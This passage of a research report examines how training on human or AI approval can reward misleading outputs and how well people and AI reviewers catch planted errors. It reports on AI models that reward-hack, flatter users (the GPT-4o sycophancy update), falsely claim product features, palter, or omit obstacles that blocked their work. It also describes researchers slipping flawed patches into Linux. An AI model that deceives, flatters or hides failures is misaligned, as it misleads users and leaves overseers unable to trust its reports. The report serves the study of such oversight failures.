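Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups, the one with questions and the general reward model. They gave both models the full story and asked the one answering the questions to reason before choosing an answer. They also replaced the original Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. Accuracy now rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, although their appendix gives the rise as 36 to 70 percent. They no longer saw any reward hacking, which is when a model gets a higher reward without doing the task better.

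It is less clear which repair stopped the reward hacking. When the researchers removed the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking didn't return. So the new model or the new instructions may have been enough to stop it. This contradicts the critique's summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information.

Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, since it requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises. A model doesn't meet this definition if accuracy stays at chance while its arguments become more persuasive, but people would still approve more of its mistakes.

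The biggest gap is that no people judged the repaired model's answers. About 28 percent of them were still wrong, and the rerun doesn't show how convincing those were. In Wen's experiment, people approved 46.7 percent of wrong answers before the model's training and 70.2 percent after. At those rates, the share of all answers in the rerun that were both wrong and approved would have fallen from about 24 to 20 percent, even though people would have become much worse at catching mistakes.

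The critique weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But most of the descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this part. The experiment's other weaknesses are its small group of ten evaluators, a barely statistically significant increase in their mistakes (*p* = 0.049), and a reward based on two easy tests instead of human ratings.

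### Was this ordinary training?

Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They said that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that companies without the computing power of the leading labs may still have this problem. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check a long article for every answer, and that they had never instructed the model to mislead anyone or deliberately rewarded it for doing so.

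The point about time is reasonable, since reading 5,000 tokens takes roughly 15 minutes and the human evaluators had three. But someone with three minutes can still look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. Wen and colleagues cited earlier experiments in which human judges also didn't see the whole story, but those judges had other help, including a tool that showed whether quotations were genuine.

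A commenter on the post had a different complaint. The reply described the flaws in the reward models as part of the design, but neither the commenter nor the researchers who cited the experiment had understood it that way. The complaint seems fair, because Wen's paper says it studies a standard version of RLHF and contrasts this with earlier work that used rewards designed to be exploited.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. But they dispute how much Wen's results show about standard training, and they think the flaws probably inflated the effects considerably.

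### Could the model have been right?

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the model was able to give correct answers. If a story is missing the part that settles the question, the model can only guess. If the reward model isn't given the story either, it can't score the right guesses higher, so training mostly selects for persuasive arguments. With the full story, the model can often find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it. So Wen's result and the rerun can both be correct for their own conditions. Those conditions roughly match the two regimes of the previous section, one where correct work is available to select and one where it isn't.

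In another of Wen's experiments, however, the model became more accurate when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct answers. Since it could improve somewhat, the information missing from the reward model must have been part of the problem.

Despite the improvement, people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, training had improved the model's answers but not its explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure. Correct answers were not enough for approval, which is one reason to train models to produce work that people can check.

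The programming model wrote a correct program about 35 percent of the time before training. Correct programs pass the two easy tests, so the reward never favoured a wrong program over a correct one. Accuracy still didn't improve, probably because selection works separately on each problem. If a small model can't solve a problem at all, it can earn the reward only by writing a wrong program that passes the easy tests. The share of wrong programs didn't grow in Zhang's similar experiment, so this outcome isn't inevitable.

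Nearly all of these questions and problems would be easy for today's models, which are far more capable. The concern still applies because people also give these models much harder work, including work that nobody has the time or knowledge to check.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

In another experiment, training on ratings made a model mislead people even though it always had the facts it needed to be honest. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of three products with their prices and features, while the shopper had to ask about the features. For example, a shopper might want a television with 8K resolution when none of the three had it.

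The researchers compared two kinds of training, both with a language model playing the shopper and rating the chatbot. In the first, the model gave its rating right after the conversation and the decision to buy. In the second, which the researchers call hindsight, the model first learned whether the product met the shopper's needs.

The shopper's true score was −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable product.

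When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, the shopper's satisfaction rose throughout training while the real score fell below zero. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

Hindsight helps because a television works the same way whatever the chatbot led the shopper to expect. The researchers simulated the outcomes, and they argue that the method can work even if the simulation contains mistakes, as long as the simulated outcomes don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper.

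Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Half used each chatbot, and everyone rated the one they used twice, on a scale from 1 to 5. Before the second rating, buyers found out whether the product met their requirements, and could then return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
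| Real score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would think the two chatbots were equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings were not significantly related to how well they had done.

This study avoids the main objection to Wen's experiment, because the chatbot had access to the right answer. But the shoppers couldn't check what it told them, much like the raters in Lang's theory, who see only a log. The ratings used in training also came from a language model, so the study doesn't prove that real people's ratings would have had the same effect. And nobody in the study used the chatbot before training, so only the simulated results show how its performance changed during training.

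Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction while lowering the real score in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice. A chatbot trained this way only on shopping did slightly worse than before on general tests of whether it invents facts, tells users what they want to hear and protects privacy. Its average score on invented facts, where higher is better, fell from 0.44 to 0.43, while training with hindsight raised it to 0.50.

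Training on ratings can also make a model more misleading without making it say anything false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured several kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF. Training increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. In a shopping test, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A car seller palters by praising the new tyres to draw attention away from the failing engine. A rater who checks each sentence against the facts would find nothing wrong, because the problem is what the seller leaves out.

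### The ChatGPT update that users liked

The clearest case from a widely used system is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

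OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. The company's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

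Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

The trial wasn't much of an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. If users like being flattered, both the training and the trial will favour a model that flatters them. The expert testers instead judged how the model ought to behave, and they came closer to noticing the problem.

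This is good evidence that approval can push a real product in a bad direction, but weaker evidence that training favours errors people can't see. Several things changed at once, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects. It also didn't report whether the model made more false statements, or whether users missed more of them. And within about two days, OpenAI could tell from early usage and feedback that something was wrong.

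The case does fit a distinction that Chandna and colleagues make between ratings from users and ratings from raters whom a company pays. They say that training on users' ratings has already led deployed models to mislead people, but are less sure how often this happens with paid raters. Paid raters can follow instructions to check facts and have no personal stake in the answer, whereas a user who wants to hear that their business plan is brilliant may reward the model for saying so.

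### Obstacles that go unmentioned

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most tests of whether they behave as intended. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Checkers are especially likely to miss omissions like these. The accompanying *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

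Approval training could plausibly cause this. If a model reports that it couldn't open one of five files, the user may be disappointed and give it a low rating. If it summarises the other four without mentioning the fifth, the user may never realise that anything is missing.

However, OpenAI's finding doesn't show that approval training caused the omissions. The new models differ from the old one in many ways, including using fewer tokens, and a model that writes less may leave out obstacles along with everything else. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can often report an obstacle when told to.

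## Can AI reviewers catch what people miss?

AI reviewers catch many errors that people miss, at least in code and research papers. In tests from 2026, the best systems found about 70 to 80 percent of planted errors, while medical reviewers in the 1990s and 2000s found about 30 percent. The errors and papers were different, so we can't tell from these figures how much better the AI systems are. AI reviewers also raise false alarms and, like people, often miss omissions.

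### A critic for ChatGPT's code

In one early experiment, people and language models reviewed code containing the same planted errors. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in programs written by ChatGPT. OpenAI paid contractors to add subtle bugs to the programs and describe each one as if they had found it in a code review. It asked them to choose bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts.

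The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a program. Even so, they found far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they lacked knowledge or the bugs were hard. So some of the gap may come from what people bothered to write down, as Greenhalgh argued about peer review.

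CriticGPT also found problems in real training data. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they had people review the answer again with its critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that low only 6 percent of the time. The critiques may have biased some reviewers toward a lower rating, but they probably also pointed out real errors. In the other 76 percent of cases, the reviewers didn't think CriticGPT had found anything that serious.

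CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and their reviews contained fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so their edits did more to remove false alarms than to catch bugs CriticGPT had missed.

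The researchers also tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a contractor had already caught. People preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these bugs to human ones 63 percent of the time, compared with more than 80 percent for the planted bugs. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, as expected of a set that included only bugs someone had already noticed. Training on planted bugs had also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among them.

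### How many errors do newer systems find?

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of them at a cost of about 30 cents per paper, and the worst found 30. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics, and their best system found 71.6 percent. It also used GPT-5.5, but reviewed one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5.5 to review a whole paper at once, it found 59.8 percent.

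*Auditing AI peer reviewers* gives the most detailed results, from tests of twelve systems on 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. Some systems received a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others received almost 6,000 words of instructions on what to check. The systems included Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and look up papers, and the researchers' own Skepthical, a team of AI programs that must run calculations and read cited papers.

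The table shows the percentage of planted errors that five of the systems found, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning. The last column is the percentage of their objections to untouched papers that were clearly wrong.

| System | Claims about cited papers | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | Wrong objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short request | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60 / 64 | 9 / 9 |
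| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 | 3 / 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 | 5 / 12 |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 | 4 / 7 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 | 3 / 4 |

A panel of language models decided whether each review had found each error. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions, all about one paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had counted an error as found, but the researcher disagreed, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

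Detection rates varied widely by model. Given the short request, GPT-5.5 found 60 percent of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12 percent. A much smaller model trained on about 79,000 reviews from AI conferences had evidently learned to write something like a review but not to find errors, since it found less than 2 percent of them in either field.

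Instructions also affect how many errors AI reviewers catch, especially weaker models. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, two older models found 12.1 percent of 145 planted errors, and 22.2 percent when they were also told to cross-check the paper's claims. The two models gave papers average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, including papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4. They found fewer errors when they could see the figures, and half of their reviews of text-only papers described figures they hadn't received.

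### Which errors do they miss?

AI reviewers are much better at checking numbers than at checking what a paper says about other people's work. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the capable systems found, on average, 9 percent of the subtle errors about cited papers in astrophysics and 24 percent of the blatant ones. For errors in numbers in the same field, they found 54 percent of the subtle ones and 72 percent of the blatant ones. In machine learning, they found 22 percent of the subtle errors about cited papers and 52 percent of the blatant ones.

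The severity labels predict detection less well for the general errors. On the machine learning papers, systems found 71 percent of the subtle errors, 45 percent of the middle group and 81 percent of the blatant ones. The subtle errors included typos, which are easy to see. The middle group included references to evidence that appeared nowhere in the paper, which a reader can confirm only by searching the whole paper.

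Results conflict on how well AI reviewers catch mathematical errors. Nguyen's best system found 85 percent of the errors in experiments and 83 percent of the false claims, but only 47 percent of small mathematical edits, such as a flipped sign. GPT-5.5 did much better on mathematics in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. One possible reason is that some of Nguyen's edits weren't real errors. The researchers checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 invalid and 5 ambiguous. The doubtful ones were mostly small numerical edits and claims about evidence.

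Omissions are the clearest weakness. Seven of Litvak's 100 errors escaped every system, and all seven were deletions. For example, Litvak deleted the statement on measures and exclusions from one paper, and none of the systems flagged that it was missing.

Models have struggled to spot omissions even when they could see the original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. An ordinary file-comparison program can do this instantly. A model scored well only if it named most of the missing lines and few others. The best model averaged 71 percent, and no model scored above 40 percent on changes to computer code. When the researchers instead inserted stray lines into poems, the three models they tested scored about 99 percent.

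Fu and colleagues think the cause is the attention mechanism in language models, which connects each word with other words in the input. A gap contains no words for it to connect. Putting a marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by about a third, which supports this explanation. But a reviewer can't use such markers, because anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

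The models in that test are now old. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) repeated it with a somewhat newer one, Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 23 or 45 percent on the code changes, depending on how the researchers set up the request. The model still named most of the missing lines, so its low scores probably came from false alarms, where it named lines that weren't missing. The latest models may do better.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same weakness in AI systems that check medical notes. A checker can quote a wrong dose as evidence of an error, but has nothing to quote when a symptom is missing. The researchers used an automatic search to improve the checker's instructions, and the best version it found had the checker work through a list. Like a human reviewer using the CONSORT checklist, the checker could then look for each item in turn instead of having to notice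 what was missing.

### What running code and reading sources adds

Running code helps an AI reviewer check calculations. With the same model and long instructions, Claude Code found 91 percent of the number errors in the astrophysics papers, compared with 79 percent for the model without tools. For mathematics, the figures were 71 and 55 percent. Claude Code did not do reliably better on the machine learning papers, which contain fewer equations and numbers to check.

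Giving an AI reviewer tools doesn't by itself make it catch more errors. When Claude Code got only the short request, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any multi-line scripts. It found 29 percent of the errors, fewer than the same model found without tools. Even with the long instructions, it never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have.

Skepthical has to download cited papers, and in astrophysics it found 47 percent of the errors about those papers, compared with 27 percent for Claude Code. This advantage disappeared in machine learning. A reader who knew the field could have spotted 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning without opening the source, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seem to have better knowledge of the machine learning literature, so looking up the source added less.

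Skepthical checks only a limited number of citations per paper, and its citation check usually failed because it had never selected the false claim for checking. It also costs \$2.41 per paper, about four times as much as a single model with the long instructions. Because it combines models from three companies, we can't tell how much of its success comes from the enforced checks.

### The cost of false alarms

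For most of the systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, fewer than 10 percent of the objections to untouched papers were clearly wrong. Mathematical objections were the least reliable, with 30 percent wrong in astrophysics and 67 percent wrong in machine learning. The researchers judged these objections with Skepthical's own mathematics checker, which may have favoured Skepthical.

Systems can also find more errors by objecting more readily. With a shorter version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 found 69 percent of the astrophysics errors, almost as many as Skepthical. But 17 percent of its objections to untouched papers were wrong, compared with 3 percent of Skepthical's.

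Even correct objections take time to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper, to find seven planted errors in each. Many of the other comments may have been valid, but someone would have to check them. When Nguyen and colleagues put their reviewer online, users liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283, most often because the comment described a problem that didn't exist. Users voted on only 2.5 percent of the comments, so these counts are a rough guide.

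A shorter list of suspected errors would be easier to check but would leave out more of the real ones. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors that each undermined a key claim of a paper, and asked models to rank the passages most likely to contain a serious error. The best model, GPT-5, included the passage with the planted error in its top ten 39.1 percent of the time and in its top three 19.2 percent of the time.

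### Do they find real errors as well?

One AI reviewer that did well on planted errors did much worse on real ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers. Their system found more than 70 percent of those that affected a paper's main claims and fewer of those that affected minor details. When they gave it papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, it identified the error in 16 percent of them, or 26 percent if complaints similar to the actual error also counted.

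The planted contradictions may have been too easy to spot. A language model wrote them, and people who read a sample of 50 said about a third didn't fit the surrounding text. Nguyen and colleagues also used language models to plant their errors, and warn that these may be the kinds of mistakes language models notice.

But the withdrawn papers were also harder in other ways. Most were about theoretical mathematics or physics, while the system was designed for machine learning papers. Some authors gave only a vague reason for withdrawing. One wrote of a flaw in Lemma 9, a step in the paper's argument. The AI reviewer had called the lemma's proof unconvincing, but this didn't count as an exact match. The true gap between planted and real errors is therefore probably smaller than the measured gap.

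AI reviewers can find some real errors that people have missed. Bianchi and colleagues' checker did so in published AI papers, but nobody knows what share of the real errors it found.

### Do AI reviewers miss the same errors as each other?

Different AI reviewers find partly different errors, so combining them helps, but they miss the same errors more often than we would expect by chance. Litvak's systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

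Nguyen's six models together found 83.3 percent of the errors, while the best one alone found 71.6 percent. If their misses had been independent, less than 1 percent of the errors would have escaped all six, but about 17 percent did. Some of those may not have been real errors, since the researchers doubted 7 of the 40 they checked by hand. Some of Litvak's 100 planted errors may not have been real either, because Litvak didn't check them all by hand. But a deleted disclosure is a real omission, and none of Litvak's systems noticed it.

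Systems that work differently may be especially useful together. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found that in astrophysics, Skepthical was the best system on citations and Claude Code was the best on numbers, and that the errors they found overlapped about as much as chance would predict.

Combining reviewers' comments also adds up their false alarms. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments on ten papers. Many must have been duplicates, but someone would still have to sort through them all.

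### Do AI reviewers and people miss the same errors?

The best direct comparison is still OpenAI's experiment with code, in which models found more bugs than people did, but OpenAI didn't report how many bugs were found only by models or only by people. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments on 70 research papers with the original human reviews. On average, about 7 paragraphs per paper received comments from both people and AI systems, another 9 only from people, and another 15 only from AI systems.

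People wrote 39 percent of all the comments but 80 percent of those about novelty and other issues affecting the whole paper. The AI systems wrote more about experiments, specific claims and mathematics. This suggests that the two are useful together, but we can't tell from this which errors either would miss, because a person who didn't comment on a paragraph may have seen nothing wrong with it or may have noticed a small problem and not mentioned it.

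Tests with known errors suggest that the best AI reviewers catch a much larger share of number errors than people do. Cole's 260 readers found about 5 percent of the discrepancies in a trial report, and practised searchers found only 46 percent in other reports. The best AI reviewers found 80 to 90 percent of the planted number errors. The people and the models checked different papers, but a model can quickly compare hundreds of numbers that most people skim.

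AI reviewers may also avoid some human weaknesses. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* found that adding prestigious or obscure affiliations to papers did not change scores or detection rates, although it cites earlier work that did find such a bias. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found no sign of satisfaction of search, since a blatant error in a paper didn't measurably reduce detection of the others. The study couldn't fully rule out the effect, because every altered copy contained several errors.

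Failing to notice omissions seems to be the main weakness that people and AI reviewers share. Human reviewers rarely asked for missing information about harms or protocols, and the AI systems overlooked Litvak's deletions. Nobody seems to have given people and current models the same papers with the same deletions, so we don't know how much their misses overlap.

### Training against an AI reviewer

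Training on an AI reviewer's verdicts changes which errors survive but doesn't remove the selection problem, because selection depends on what the reviewer approves, whether the reviewer is a person or a machine.

With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 missed about 20 percent of the number errors in astrophysics and 82 percent of the errors about cited papers. If developers repeatedly trained a model on papers in which this reviewer found no error, the ratio of errors about cited papers to number errors would be more than 60 times as high after three rounds as at the start. Both kinds could still become rarer, but a growing share of the remaining errors would be false claims about sources. This is only a calculation, since these benchmarks tested reviewers without training a model against them.

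A single AI reviewer could be worse than a group of people in one respect, because it may miss the same errors every time, as Litvak's repeated runs suggest. In a group, one rater may catch what another misses. Egashira's experiments showed that consistent mistakes by a checker can do more damage in training than random ones. McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics may remove some human biases from ratings but add new, consistent ones.

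The reviewer may also favour work that resembles its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that language models tend to favour their own writing when they judge text. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. If the model being trained is similar to its reviewer, this bias could reward it for repeating mistakes they share. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found no such favouritism when models judged whether reviews had found particular errors, but those models had a description of each planted error, which a reviewer normally wouldn't have during training.

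Training also lets a model make many attempts until one gets past the reviewer, which can be hard for a critic to deal with. McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming problems many times, then showed people one correct program and one faulty one. Critiques from their critic model didn't significantly help people choose the correct program. The critic made only one attempt at each critique, so more computing time might have helped.

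Requiring approval from both a person and an AI reviewer would let fewer errors through, but it could even more strongly favour the kinds of error that both tend to miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person misses 70 percent of wrong numbers and 95 percent of omissions, while an AI reviewer misses 20 percent and 90 percent. If their misses are independent within each kind, 14 percent of the wrong numbers and about 86 percent of the omissions get past both. Each round of training would then multiply the ratio of omissions to wrong numbers by about six, compared with 4.5 for the AI reviewer alone and 1.4 for the person alone.

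## How can planted errors be used to improve oversight?

A supervisor can use planted errors to estimate how many real errors a checker has missed, and planting them regularly may keep the checker attentive. But planting errors doesn't by itself enable a checker to catch the kinds of errors it consistently misses. The remedies with better evidence are a reviewer with different expertise and, for some software, a proof that a machine can check.

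### Estimating how many errors are left

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of the next catch has a mark. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with suggesting the same method for computer programs. One person plants known bugs in a program, a second person debugs it, and the supervisor counts how many planted and original bugs the second person found.

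If the supervisor plants *S* errors and the checker finds *s* of them, along with *n* natural errors, then:

estimated number of natural errors = *n* × *S* / *s*

Suppose the checker finds 8 of 20 planted errors, or 40 percent, and 12 natural ones. If the checker finds natural errors at the same rate, there were 30 of them (12 × 20 / 8), and 18 remain undetected.

Suppose the natural errors are harder to see than the planted ones, and the checker finds only 20 percent of them. If the checker found 12, there are 60 in total and 48 remain. But the checker still finds 8 of the 20 planted errors, so the estimated total is still 30, and no one can tell from the counts that it is too low.

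The Air Force report warned of this problem, explaining that when some bugs are harder for everyone to find, the method in effect estimates the number of easy ones. The estimate probably gets worse late in a project, because the remaining natural errors are the ones that earlier checkers missed, while the planted ones are new. The gap in detection rates between planted and natural errors was small for student spreadsheets but large for the AI reviewer, which found most planted contradictions but few of the errors behind withdrawn papers.

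One remedy is to estimate each kind of error separately. Suppose the 20 planted errors were 10 slips and 10 omissions, and the checker found 7 of the slips and 1 of the omissions. If the 12 natural errors found were 9 slips and 3 omissions, the estimates are about 13 slips and 30 omissions. The total is then 43 errors, compared with 30 when both kinds are pooled. But the estimate for omissions depends on the single planted omission that the checker found. If the checker had found 2, the estimate would have been 15 omissions.

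Small samples make the estimate imprecise, even when all errors are equally hard to find. In the Air Force report's example, a program has 80 natural bugs and 20 planted ones, and a debugger finds 25 bugs in total. If 5 of those are planted, the method correctly estimates 80 natural bugs. If 4 are planted, the estimate is 105, and if 6 are planted, it is 63. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) showed how to calculate margins of uncertainty for Mills's method. If a checker found 8 of 20 planted errors and 12 natural ones, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 percent, so the total number of natural errors could be anywhere from 19 to 63.

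Evidence on how well such estimates work in practice is limited. *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, a study of the related methods that software inspectors use, noted that few studies had compared the predicted number of remaining defects with the actual number.

The estimate is still useful as a warning, because a checker who finds only 2 of 20 planted errors has almost certainly missed many real errors too. Finding 19 would show only that the checker can find errors similar to the planted ones.

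### Planting errors all the time

Airport security routinely plants fake threats. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, and the screener is supposed to stop the bag. Afterwards the screener learns that the threat was fake. The employer gets a detection rate for each screener, and screeners find out what they missed, which peer reviewers almost never do.

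The false threats also make targets less rare, which should weaken the prevalence effect. Suppose Ana, the imaginary checker from earlier, checks 1,000 answers, of which 10 are wrong. With the threshold that gives her the fewest total mistakes, she catches about 3 of the 10. A supervisor then mixes in 100 planted errors, so that one answer in ten is wrong. If Ana can't tell the planted errors from the natural ones and lowers her threshold to suit the new error rate, she will catch 6 or 7 of the 10 natural errors. But she will also have to read 100 more answers, and she will object to about 16 sound ones instead of 1.

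Real people may not adjust this neatly. In laboratory searches, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. This is encouraging, but the participants were searching pictures, and the benefit is hard to measure at a real checkpoint because nobody can count all the weapons that get through.

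Companies that pay people to label data similarly mix in items with known answers and retrain or drop the labellers who get too many wrong. The same method would work for the ratings used in RLHF. A developer could take a good answer, plant an error in a copy, and see how often raters prefer the original. If raters notice wrong numbers but not missing caveats, the developer can find this out before training a reward model on their ratings.

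It takes many planted errors to measure one reviewer's detection rate well. A reviewer who truly catches 30 percent of errors will often score from 10 to 50 percent on a batch of ten. Estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 planted errors. A company can collect that many results over months or pool them across a team, but it can't judge a new reviewer after one afternoon.

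The supervisor should also include items without errors and count how often reviewers object to them. If reviewers lose pay for missing planted errors but face no penalty for false alarms, they will learn to object to everything.

Planted errors can also do harm if they are left in a program or a medical reply by accident, so somebody has to keep a list and take them all out. An obvious planted error might make a reviewer less likely to notice a natural one in the same document, if satisfaction of search affects people reading text as it affects people reading X-rays. It seems safer to plant errors in separate copies that nobody will use. The airport system has an advantage here because the false gun is only in the X-ray image, not in the bag.

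### Do the people being tested have to know?

Checkers who know that a particular document is a test may read it differently, so testers may be tempted not to tell them. Researchers at the University of Minnesota ran a secret test of this kind on the maintainers who review patches to Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. To show that someone could slip security flaws into open-source software, the researchers submitted patches that fixed a small problem while setting up a worse one. They say they stepped in before any of the flawed patches became part of Linux.

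The maintainers were furious when they found out. In April 2021, after the same research group sent more patches that looked suspicious, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned the university from contributing. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Developers then had to recheck more than 400 earlier contributions from the university and found that most were fine.

The researchers had some reason not to ask for permission, since an attacker wouldn't either. But they used other people's time without consent, in a project that depends on contributors acting in good faith, and risked putting a real flaw into software that many people use.

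They could have learned much the same with consent. Reviewers can agree in advance to receive tests without knowing when, as the orthopaedic reviewers in Emerson's trial did. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* tells all its reviewers once a year, and again in every invitation, that it may use their performance data for research, and they can decline. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) reported in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* that none of the reviewers in one four-year trial declined.

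Telling reviewers about the tests in advance probably doesn't distort the results either. The reviewers in Godlee's study performed about as well whether or not they knew about the study. An employer has a stronger right to test its staff than a stranger does, but the staff should still know that tests happen and what the results are for.

### What more reviewers buy

A supervisor who knows that a checker finds 29 percent of serious errors, as the *BMJ* reviewers did in the first paper they reviewed, would naturally add more checkers. If five checkers each had an independent 29 percent chance of finding any given error, together they would find 82 percent of the errors (1 − 0.71⁵).

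Reviewers would find fewer errors if they shared blind spots, as in the earlier example with three reviewers. The last column of the table assumes half the errors are easy, with a 53 percent chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 5 percent chance. A single reviewer still finds 29 percent on average.

| Reviewers | All errors equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
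| 3 | 64% | 52% |
| 5 | 82% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% |

In the last column, five reviewers find nearly all of the easy errors and less than a quarter of the hard ones. The fifth reviewer adds about 3 percentage points, compared with 7 in the column where all errors are equally hard. The spreadsheet inspectors and AI reviewers described earlier also gained less from teamwork than we would expect if they missed errors independently of each other.

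Shared blind spots also distort a method that needs no planted errors. The Air Force report attributes it to M. Hyman. Two people check the same program separately, and the errors the first one finds serve as the planted ones. If both find mostly the same errors, there probably aren't many others.

But two reviewers can also find the same errors because those errors are easy to find. Suppose there are 100 errors, half easy and half hard as in the table. Each reviewer finds about 29, and about 14 of those are the same. The estimated total is 29 × 29 / 14, or 60. Together they have found 44, so a supervisor would think 16 are left, when the real number is 56.

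Adding a reviewer who looks for different things should therefore help more, and there is some direct evidence for this from peer review. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled two trials in which a Spanish medical journal sent some papers to an extra reviewer with statistical expertise. The final versions of those papers scored 0.58 standard deviations higher for quality than the others.

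That is a respectable improvement, but it comes from 105 papers at one journal. The scores measured how fully and clearly each paper reported the research, so they don't show how many errors the statisticians caught.

### Training, checklists and time

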